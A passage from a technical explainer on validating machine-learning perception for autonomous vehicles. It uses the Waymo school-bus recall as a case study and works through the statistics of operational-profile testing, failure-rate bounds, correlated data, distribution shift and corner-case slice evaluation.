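| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent software change |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
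| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | An updated fleet's car passes a bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy was adequate |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the August release, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the feature could treat the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The feature was older than the release, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new prediction method. Waymo's field monitoring caught the September event, and its engineers traced the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent.

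In this account, the car recognised the bus well enough to yield and made its mistake afterwards. A test set of still images would not reveal this mistake, because the car could recognise every school bus in it and still make the mistake on the road. The test has to continue while the bus is stopped with its lights flashing and something prompts the car to move.

NHTSA learned of the problem separately. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the case based on a media report from Atlanta, also dated 22 September. The car in that report came from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. The two documents describe the events differently, and it is unclear whether they refer to the same incident. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency judged that other such incidents were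 likely.

In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras on school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and had used them to count 24 violations by Waymo cars by mid-January. Cameras outside the car are valuable here because, when the car's software wrongly classifies passing as allowed, there is no obvious trigger for saving the car's own recording.

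In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot, where Waymo tested two cars for four hours. *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, from FOX 7 Austin, includes a statement from Waymo that it had worked with the district to collect data on various light patterns and conditions. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed the test. A session this short can easily miss an intermittent fault. If a car fails in one encounter out of 100, a test of 50 encounters has a 60 percent chance of showing no failures.

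The January event had a different cause, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A person gave the wrong label, so retraining the classifier would not by itself prevent this error.

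These events suggest several test cases:

| Event | Condition to test |
|---|---|
| The car decides it is blocking the bus | A long wait beside an active bus, with the car in a position to obstruct it |
| The car drives around the front of the bus | An approach from a side street, with children getting off |
| The assistant gives a wrong answer | Active signals that the car's sensors can see, with a remote answer that contradicts them |

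### What the public documents leave out

The regulator's documents don't show whether Waymo added any such cases to a permanent test set. The recall report states that the update went out after "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests. It also leaves out how many stopped school buses were in the training or test data, how many had a stop arm out, and whether an existing school-bus test passed when it should have failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the August release exposed a gap in the data, a gap in the tests or a design error that more data would not have fixed.

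NHTSA asked for much of this in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, every related test and simulation, and an explanation of how Waymo detects and classifies such buses. The number of encounters matters most for a failure rate, since 24 violations in 500 encounters would be far more alarming than 24 in 500,000. In its November filing, NHTSA marked even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

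The agency did disclose that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the incident rate, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete. If the count ran until the query opened, it includes about nine months of school after the update, so the rate could have fallen by three quarters and most incidents would still have come later. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but the January event shows that the same violation could still happen in at least one way after the update.

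Developers can act on a discovered gap before they have new data. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove into it at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its operations the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood, while it worked on a permanent remedy. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction in November 2025, a halt to driverless operation from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo disagreed.

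## How is performance in ordinary conditions measured, and how much test data does it take?

Developers estimate how often a classifier will fail in ordinary use by testing it on inputs drawn at random according to the operational profile, the mix of conditions in actual use. Searching for unlisted gaps can reveal where the classifier fails, but it doesn't measure this rate.

### Sampling from the operational profile

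Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the failure rate in use as

$$\theta=\int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the probability density of scenario $x$ in operation, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 otherwise. A scenario drawn at random from the profile therefore has a probability $\theta$ of producing a failure. If a tester draws many of them, the expected share of failures is also $\theta$, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate. If the scenarios come from some other distribution, the same calculation estimates the failure rate for that distribution instead.

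*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), an audit catalogue from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, builds on this idea with the example of a factory where 80 percent of metal parts are blue and 20 percent are red. A scratch detector that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly would score 80 percent on a random sample, matching its accuracy in the factory, but 50 percent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

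The catalogue's auditors therefore want a written definition of how inputs arise, what technical conditions they must meet and how to draw a sample, detailed enough for a third party to repeat the test. Test data count as representative if the tester drew them independently and at random under this definition. The EU's AI Act requires representative data but doesn't define the term precisely. Random sampling is stricter than comparing histograms of listed parameters, because it also tends to get the frequencies right for properties that nobody listed. People can read a written definition differently, so the catalogue relies on what an "average informed user" would understand by it, an approach borrowed from the law. A bigger practical problem is that developers can't sample at random from an operation that hasn't started yet, so they have to make do with recordings from similar vehicles or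 hospitals.

The test data need not have the same mix as operation, but the tester must know how the two mixes differ. The sample with equal numbers of red and blue parts can still give an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy if the tester chose parts at random within each colour and weights the two accuracies by 0.8 and 0.2. Zhao and colleagues note that scenario-based tests can estimate reliability in this way if testers know the profile. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use a similar method on a finer scale. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each, and combine the results according to the profile.

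Tests chosen to expose faults usually lack such weights. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems which found that over 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults and hardly change the failure rate.

### Stop signs in snow

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, a paper in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's journal, argue that test results are hard to extend to a whole operating domain because test sets may be biased or lack critical situations. They demonstrate this by altering the images in two existing datasets:

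| Model | Measure | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign recogniser | Miss rate | 3.33% | 32.6% with synthetic snow |
| Railway-track segmentation | Overlap with correct pixels, out of 100 | 57.68 | 43.87 with synthetic fog |

The railway images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of the chosen labels, but the labels didn't include fog.

The stop-sign miss rate for the whole domain depends on how many of the signs a car encounters are in snow. If real snow has the same effect as the synthetic kind, the overall miss rate is about 3.9 percent when 2 percent of signs are in snow and about 9.2 percent when 20 percent are. Without the profile, we know only that the rate lies between the two measured figures, and even that assumes the original images represent all other conditions.

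Sahu and Carlan propose adding data that lower the model's score, because they consider a test good if it reveals defects. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting score depends on how hard the testers looked for them. One set of synthetic images, designed to produce missing patterns of activity inside the network, gave a miss rate of 98.33 percent, which shouldn't be expected on the road. Sahu and Carlan also added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs, which lowered the miss rate to 7.9 percent on the snowy images it accepted. They don't report how many images it rejected, so the lower rate is hard to interpret.

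### Which rates to measure

Accuracy can hide a high miss rate when hazards are rare, as with the hypothetical pedestrian detector that never reports anything. It is more useful to fix the false-alarm rate at a level the whole system can tolerate and report the miss rate at that false-alarm rate. Developers should choose the threshold on the validation set, not the test set.

A tolerable error rate is easier to judge per hour or per mile than per image. A detector that makes ten decisions a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 does so 3.6 times an hour, far too often for emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of how to set a limit from the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. In that example, unintended braking by the system must be no more frequent than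 rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Engineers estimate the average distance between these collisions by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of them.

Researchers often report the AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, including those nobody would use. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that the AUC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. Suppose one image patch in 10,000 contains a pedestrian, and a detector finds 95 percent of pedestrians with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The detector raises about 105 false alarms for every pedestrian it finds, even though both rates look excellent.

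Calibration matters when other software uses the classifier's score as a probability. If a detector gives each patch in a group a 2 percent chance of containing a pedestrian and 10 percent of them do, software that weighs the risk of braking against the risk of hitting someone will underestimate the risk of hitting someone by a factor of five. Developers can check calibration by grouping test cases by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that are real hazards. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because if 1 percent of patches contain pedestrians, a detector that gives every patch a score of 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which patches contain them.

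### How many trials without a miss?

Suppose a detector's true miss rate is $p$. The probability that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is below 5 percent, a tester who sees no misses can rule out a miss rate of $p$ or higher with 95 percent confidence. The number of trials needed is therefore

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

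because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Read the other way, $n$ trials without a miss give an upper bound of about $3/n$. The example in ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning for distance driven, with a Poisson model in place of separate trials.

Each miss that occurs during the test raises the number of trials needed:

| Misses seen | Trials to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 |
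|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 10,500 | about 105,000 |

Testers should decide which row they are using before they start. If they keep extending the test after each miss until the results satisfy one of the rows, a bad detector has more than a 5 percent chance of passing.

A good detector can also fail this test. One that misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a miss. Even a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 fails about a quarter of the time. A developer who expects a detector to be only slightly better than the limit therefore needs a much larger test that allows some misses.

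Each trial in this table is a pedestrian, not an image. If 1 percent of randomly chosen images contain one pedestrian each, the tester needs about 300,000 images to get 2,995 pedestrians. The tester can't reduce the labelling by using the detector under test to find the images with pedestrians, because the test would then leave out pedestrians the detector misses.

Schweighofer and colleagues consider a classifier that must be 90 percent accurate and scores 94 percent on a test. With 100 test samples, a classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 90 percent would score 94 percent or higher 11.7 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show that the requirement is met. With 200 samples that chance falls to 3.2 percent, which is low enough at the usual 5 percent significance level.

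They also warn that repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by chance. If a developer tries 20 inadequate models on the same test set, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent if the results are independent. The standard remedy is to divide the 5 percent limit by the number of tests. This correction is unnecessary if one model must pass every test before release, because a model that falls short on any requirement has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that requirement, and therefore of being released.

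### Frames from the same clip

These calculations assume independent trials, but a camera records the same pedestrian many times in a second. If the detector misses a person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. With $m$ frames per clip and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors in any two of them, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the estimated error rate. With 30 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+29\times0.5=15.5$, so a test set of 30,000 frames is equivalent to roughly 1,900 independent frames. If the detector misses nothing, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 in 650 rather than 1 in 10,000.

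Those frames come from 1,000 clips. Extracting more frames from each clip can't raise the effective number above $1{,}000/0.5=2{,}000$, so only new clips help much. Clips from the same street or the same evening may also be correlated, which lowers the effective number further.

The correlation that matters, $\rho$, is between the detector's errors, not between the images' appearance. A test with no misses can't show how misses cluster, so the developer has to take $\rho$ from earlier tests or from similar detectors. A cautious alternative is to treat each clip as one trial. If the detector misses nothing in 1,000 independent clips, then with 95 percent confidence it would miss something in fewer than about 0.3 percent of clips.

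Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming that tests are independent is sometimes conservative and sometimes not. In some of their scenarios, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a long run of successes can be a sign that the tests are strongly correlated and so provide little information.

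### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to flight control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a required failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.1 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for one failure. If the software processes ten inputs a second, it can fail on no more than about 3 in $10^{15}$ inputs to meet the requirement.

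Software that acts rarely takes less time to test. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. For a classifier, that test would still require more than 400 million independent, correctly labeled inputs.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from steady improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Developers who plot a falling error rate over successive versions of a classifier also can't check whether the trend continues at rates too low to measure.

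Road deaths are too rare for a test fleet to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars do no worse. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

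Fleets have since grown, and Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week in 2025. At that rate, 275 million miles takes less than three years, although 8.8 billion still takes about 85. But those miles accumulate after release, and Kalra and Paddock's argument is about proof before release. The software also changes over time, so the miles may not all count as evidence for the current version. Kalra and Paddock accept that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

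### Using evidence from before the test

One reply is that assessors rarely start from complete ignorance. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare or absent, the result depends heavily on the starting distribution, which few people could fully justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable starting distribution that fits them.

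Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose the assessor has a prior confidence $a$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $g$, and wants to claim that it is below a less demanding bound $b$. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that doesn't has a rate just above $b$. After $n$ trials without a failure, confidence in the claim is then at least

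$$\frac{a(1-g)^n}{a(1-g)^n+(1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

The first row of the table gives their results for a goal of performing one hundred times better than human drivers. The second row shows what the same formula gives for a classifier with a goal of 1 miss in 10,000.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | 90% prior confidence in the goal | 10% prior confidence | Classical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more deaths per mile than human drivers | 69 million miles | 476 million miles | 275 million miles |
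| Miss rate below 1 in 1,000 | 830 trials | 5,710 trials | 2,995 trials |

The saving is less impressive than it looks. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is already at least 90 percent sure that it is as safe as one. The 69 million miles raise that confidence only to 95 percent. Without further evidence, no amount of testing can support a bound lower than the goal.

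The 90 percent confidence therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. That is reasonable for a whole car with such a subsystem, but 90 percent confidence in a learned detector by itself is much harder to justify.

A failure can greatly increase the amount of test data this method requires, and the type of failure matters. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who knows that a classifier has made one error but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. In that case, a finite number of further successes would restore the lost confidence. But if the assessor learns that the error was a false alarm, and has prior evidence only about the two error types combined, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no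 number of successes restores it. This happens because the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that any classifier good enough to meet the goal makes only misses, in which case a false alarm shows that this classifier isn't good enough. Pooling the errors hid this problem, so an assessment intended to be cautious was too optimistic. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, the number of successes needed is finite again. Developers therefore need to log misses and false alarms separately and collect prior evidence on both.

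### Redundancy and the rest of the system

If a camera detector and a radar detector each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. A developer could then support a claim of a very low combined miss rate by testing each detector on a few thousand pedestrians.

The problem is assuming that the two detectors' misses are independent. Suppose 1 percent of encounters happen in weather that makes each detector miss 5 percent of pedestrians, and the remaining misses are spread evenly over other conditions. Each detector still misses 1 in 1,000 overall. But even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both detectors now miss the same pedestrian about 25 times in a million. Showing by test that the joint rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials, which redundancy was supposed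 to make unnecessary.

Butler and Finelli make this argument about separately written programs. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such experiments can show that failures aren't independent at moderate error rates, but they can't show that failures are independent at very low ones.

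Another arrangement pairs the classifier with a backup simple enough that it may have no faults at all. The system then fails only if the classifier fails and the backup is faulty. If the classifier fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers put the chance of a faulty backup at 1 percent, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This calculation avoids assuming that two imperfect systems fail independently. However, the 1 percent is again a judgement made before the test, and the backup must be able to handle every demand.

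A classifier doesn't have to be as reliable as the whole vehicle. A car has many frames in which to notice a pedestrian, and in the design Salako and Muhammad describe, a checking channel can reject the main channel's plan and switch to a safe fallback. Engineers can then set the classifier a requirement they can test, such as 1 miss in 10,000. For this to work, they need to know how often the other safeguards fail when the classifier has missed something, which may be much more often than they fail on average.

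Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the amount of test driving. They found unresolved gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them, and none could fully replace field tests. The methods are still useful because they can turn a claim that nobody could test into several that people can test or at least argue about. But some of the safety case will then rest on judgement, and developers should say which part.

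### When the profile changes after deployment

An estimate from a random sample applies to the mix of conditions the sample was drawn from. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians by day and 1 percent at night. If 10 percent of encounters are at night, its overall miss rate is 0.19 percent. If the operator extends the service and 40 percent of encounters are at night, the overall miss rate rises to 0.46 percent, although the detector hasn't changed.

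In this case the developer can correct the estimate by reweighting the two rates. But the corrected figure is less certain, because only a tenth of the original sample was recorded at night and that tenth now carries much more weight. Reweighting also assumes that the rate within each condition stays the same. If the new night-time routes have no street lighting, the old 1 percent rate no longer applies and the developer needs new labelled data.

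Calibration can fail even when the miss rate doesn't change. Suppose a hospital calibrates a model on patients of whom 10 percent have a disease, then uses it for screening, where 1 percent do. If sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before, a patient who scores 50 percent now has only about an 8 percent chance of having the disease.

Operators can watch for such changes without labels. Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to reduce each input to a shorter list of features, then use statistical tests to compare recent inputs with the original ones. These tests can detect that the inputs have changed, but not whether the change is harmful. For example, an increase in red parts at the factory doesn't matter if the detector meets its requirement on both colours. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring performance, which requires fresh labels.

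Operational data can also be difficult to label. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no collision follows, nobody directly observes whether the car would have collided without braking. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct the missing outcome by simulating what the car and other road users would have done. Whether the braking counts as a false alarm can then depend on the simulation.

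Conservative Bayesian inference gives an idea of how much old evidence is worth in a new place. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for the claim in their example, and that its owner now wants to make the same claim in another city:

| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car | Further miles needed there without a death |
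|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80 percent confidence, the new city requires more driving than the first one did. Zhao and colleagues say this is because the assessment of the first city began with strong evidence that the car had met its engineering goal, while the second relies only on the weaker belief that the new city is no more dangerous than the first.

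## How is performance on corner cases measured, and why is it reported separately?

Suppose a test set of 10,000 images mirrors ordinary use and contains 100 corner cases. A classifier that gets 99.5 percent of the other images right but only 60 percent of the corner cases has an overall accuracy of 99.1 percent, and a reader who sees only that figure would not suspect a problem. The 60 percent is also a rough estimate, because with only 100 corner cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 69 percent.

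If an error on a corner case does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the corner cases account for about 99 percent of the expected harm. The table compares two possible improvements, counting an ordinary error as one unit of harm:

| Change | Overall accuracy | Expected harm per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 4,050 |
| Halve the ordinary errors | 99.4% | 4,025 |
| Raise corner-case accuracy from 60% to 90% | 99.4% | 1,050 |

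Both improvements bring overall accuracy to 99.4 percent, but only better corner-case accuracy reduces the harm noticeably.

An average can hide poor performance in particular conditions, as it does with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites research finding that the technology reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27 percent. The benefit does not appear on unlit roads at night, although nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness.

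### Two aims need two mixes of images

A tester who can afford 10,000 labels has to decide how many to spend on corner cases. A standard rule in survey statistics gives the most precise estimate when the number of images from group $h$ is proportional to

$$W_h\, s_h \sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)},$$

where $W_h$ is the group's share of ordinary use, $e_h$ its error rate and $s_h$ the harm per error. If the aim is only to count errors, $s_h$ is 1 for every group. For the classifier above, the rule gives very different mixes:

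| Aim | Corner cases among 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| Copy the natural mix | 100 |
| Estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible | about 660 |
| Estimate the expected harm as precisely as possible | about 8,750 |

Unweighted accuracy on the last mix would be about 65 percent, although the classifier is right 99.1 percent of the time in use. Weighting the examples can correct for this difference, but only if the tester drew the corner cases at random from those that occur in operation. Most corner cases come from fleet triggers, staged scenes or simulators, and nobody knows what share of real encounters each one represents. Developers therefore keep a random set to measure the everyday error rate and a separate set to test named rare conditions. Enlarging the random set instead is rarely practical, since finding 300 examples of a condition that appears in one of every 10,000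 images would take about three million images.

### Slices, minimum counts and pass marks

A corner-case set needs a list of slices, a minimum number of independent cases in each, and a pass mark fixed before the test. The minimum follows from the pass mark and from how good the developer expects the classifier to be. Suppose the miss rate in a slice must be below 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence:

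| Independent cases in the slice | Misses allowed | Chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 300 | 21 | about 95% |

With 100 cases, a detector twice as good as required would fail more than half the time. Even 300 may be too few if there are many slices. A detector with a 95 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent slices has only a 36 percent chance of passing them all.

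*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) recommends partitioning a certification set by operating parameters and including edge cases. It also recommends collecting the set independently of the development data, so that a good result can't come from optimising for the tested conditions.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a complete design of this kind. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that a Swedish research project built to run in a simulator. Its developers kept a verification set of 208,884 images out of development, and engineers from a different company ran the test. The set uses three human figures that are not in the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. SMIRK also has a monitor that rejects objects unlike the training data, so the car doesn't brake for a cone or a cube.

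| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

With the monitor, SMIRK met every limit. The testers also scored slices that they had chosen in advance, some for technical reasons and some for fairness:

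| Slice | Images | Found by detector alone | Found with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 208,884 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Adult woman | 69,291 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Adult man (the construction worker) | 69,292 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 69,301 | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Pedestrian touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |

SMIRK's worrying result for the child came almost entirely from misses at more than 80 metres, outside the operational design domain. Within 80 metres, it found the child 99.4 percent of the time. The testers therefore checked the limits again for the child alone, and SMIRK met them.

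The edge-of-image slice is more troubling. It makes up half a percent of the set, and the system with the monitor missed 22 percent of the pedestrians in it, about three times the 7 percent limit that applies within 50 metres. The detector alone missed 165 pedestrians in this slice and also 165 within 50 metres, so probably all its misses at close range were at the edge of the image. SMIRK still passed because the limits applied to the whole set, not to this slice separately. A miss at the edge of one frame matters less if the system detects the person in the next, which is a reason to give this slice a different kind of limit, such as a maximum delay before detection, rather than none.

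The image counts also overstate the evidence, because the pedestrian images come from only 1,848 scripted runs with three figures.

### Putting the results back together

If the slices don't overlap and their frequencies in use are known, testers can combine the separate results into an overall error rate:

$$\hat e=\sum_h W_h\,\hat e_h, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat e)=\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat e_h(1-\hat e_h)}{n_h}.$$

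Here $\hat e_h$ is the measured error rate in slice $h$ and $n_h$ is the number of independent cases in it. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) uses this approach to estimate classifier accuracy, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses it to estimate how common a type of content is.

Suppose the tester of the classifier at the start of the section keeps the 9,900 ordinary images but replaces the 100 corner cases with 1,000. The classifier makes about 50 errors on the ordinary images and 400 on the corner cases. Pooling all the images gives an error rate of 4.1 percent, which is far too high an estimate. The weighted formula gives $0.99\times0.005+0.01\times0.4$, or 0.9 percent, plus or minus about 0.14 percentage points.

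The extra 900 corner cases hardly improve the overall estimate, whose margin was already about 0.17 points, but they narrow the margin on the corner-case error rate from about 10 points to 3. Since nearly all the expected harm comes from corner cases, the estimate of harm also becomes about three times as precise.

Testers can get some of the benefits of both designs by sampling at random but giving images a higher chance of selection where the classifier seems more likely to be wrong. They record that chance and correct for it afterwards. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that a version of this method was more than six times as efficient as plain random sampling at estimating a very low error rate from 500 labels. The method needs a large pool of real, unlabelled recordings, so it can't give a weight to a staged scene.

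If testers don't know how often corner cases occur, the corner-case result is a conditional claim, such as "the detector misses 40 percent of cases like these". The percentage also depends on which cases the collectors chose, because a fog slice full of dense fog will give a higher miss rate than one full of light fog. Testers can still calculate a range for the overall error rate, which in the example is about 0.5 to 2.5 percent if corner cases make up between 0.1 and 5 percent of use. They can also calculate that corner cases must make up less than about 1.3 percent of use to keep the overall error rate below 1 percent, and check that share against traffic data.

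### Runways just outside the domain

Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on LARD 2.0's core runways, those inside the ODD, and another that also learned the "Extended ODD" runways in the margin just beyond it. They tested both at airports that neither had seen. The scores are average precision out of 100:

| Test | Trained on core runways only | Trained on core and margin runways |
|---|---|---|
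| Only core runways count as correct | 69.7 | 62.7 |
| All core and margin runways count | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| Margin runways count only where that helps the score | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Margin runways found, out of 8,178 | 4,632 | 7,808 |

In the first row, the detector trained on both kinds scores 7 points lower in the core, and Bougacha and colleagues conclude that learning the margin slightly reduces precision there. But that row counts correct detections of margin runways as false alarms, so a detector that finds more of them scores lower even if it handles the core equally well. When the scoring removes this penalty, the detector trained on both kinds scores slightly higher. Much of the apparent drop therefore seems to come from the scoring. A cleaner test would neither reward nor penalise detections of margin runways.

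The lenient score in the third row is also a poor measure of performance at the boundary, because it does not penalize misses there. The detector trained on core runways scores 68.8 despite missing 43 percent of the margin runways. The plain count in the last row is more informative.

### Obstacles in fog

Schmidt and colleagues made the Foggy Lost and Found dataset (2025) by adding fog to obstacle images. The obstacles and labels stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the fog. The two models tested were U3HS and Prior2Former. The false-alarm columns give the share of ordinary pixels that each model wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of obstacle pixels. The last column gives the probability that the team's density score ranks a foggy image as more unusual than a clear one.

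| Fog | False alarms, U3HS | False alarms, Prior2Former | Fog recognised as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 16.8% | n/a |
| Light | 45.4% | 16.0% | 60.5% |
| Medium | 43.8% | 15.3% | 70.3% |
| Dense | 40.8% | 17.6% | 88.2% |

Prior2Former is barely affected, while U3HS's false alarms rise by nearly three quarters in the lightest fog. The density score also recognises this fog least well, only a little better than guessing. A tester who used the score to choose difficult images would therefore mostly have missed the fog level at which U3HS raised the most false alarms. A test with only dense fog would have missed it too. Testing several severities is therefore worthwhile, even if the mildest looks harmless.

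### Hazards painted into real scenes

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tests planners, which choose a car's path, but its paired design is useful for classifiers too. It starts from real nuScenes recordings and uses an image editor to insert a hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle, while keeping everything else as close to the original as possible.

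They defined 21 tasks in six families of hazard. A vision-language model classified 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations of scene and task as suitable, and 3,181 edited scenes passed its quality review. People checked 168 of these scenes and accepted 163.

The human driver's recorded path can't serve as the correct answer, since it may run through the new hazard. Luo and colleagues instead mark a hazard region on the road and check whether the planned path enters it. They also calculate a clearance score, which is 0 for a path that enters the region and rises to 1 at the required distance. The table shows four of the seven planners. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average clearance score among paths that stayed out of the region.

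| Planner | Paths entering the hazard region | Clearance score, all scenes | Clearance score, paths that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 70% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% |

DrivoR did worst here, although it scored highest of the four models that Poh and colleagues tested on ordinary NAVSIM scenes. This may be partly because Luo and colleagues had to adapt planners to different cameras and inputs, but the contrast shows that a model's score on ordinary scenes can be a poor guide to how it handles hazards.

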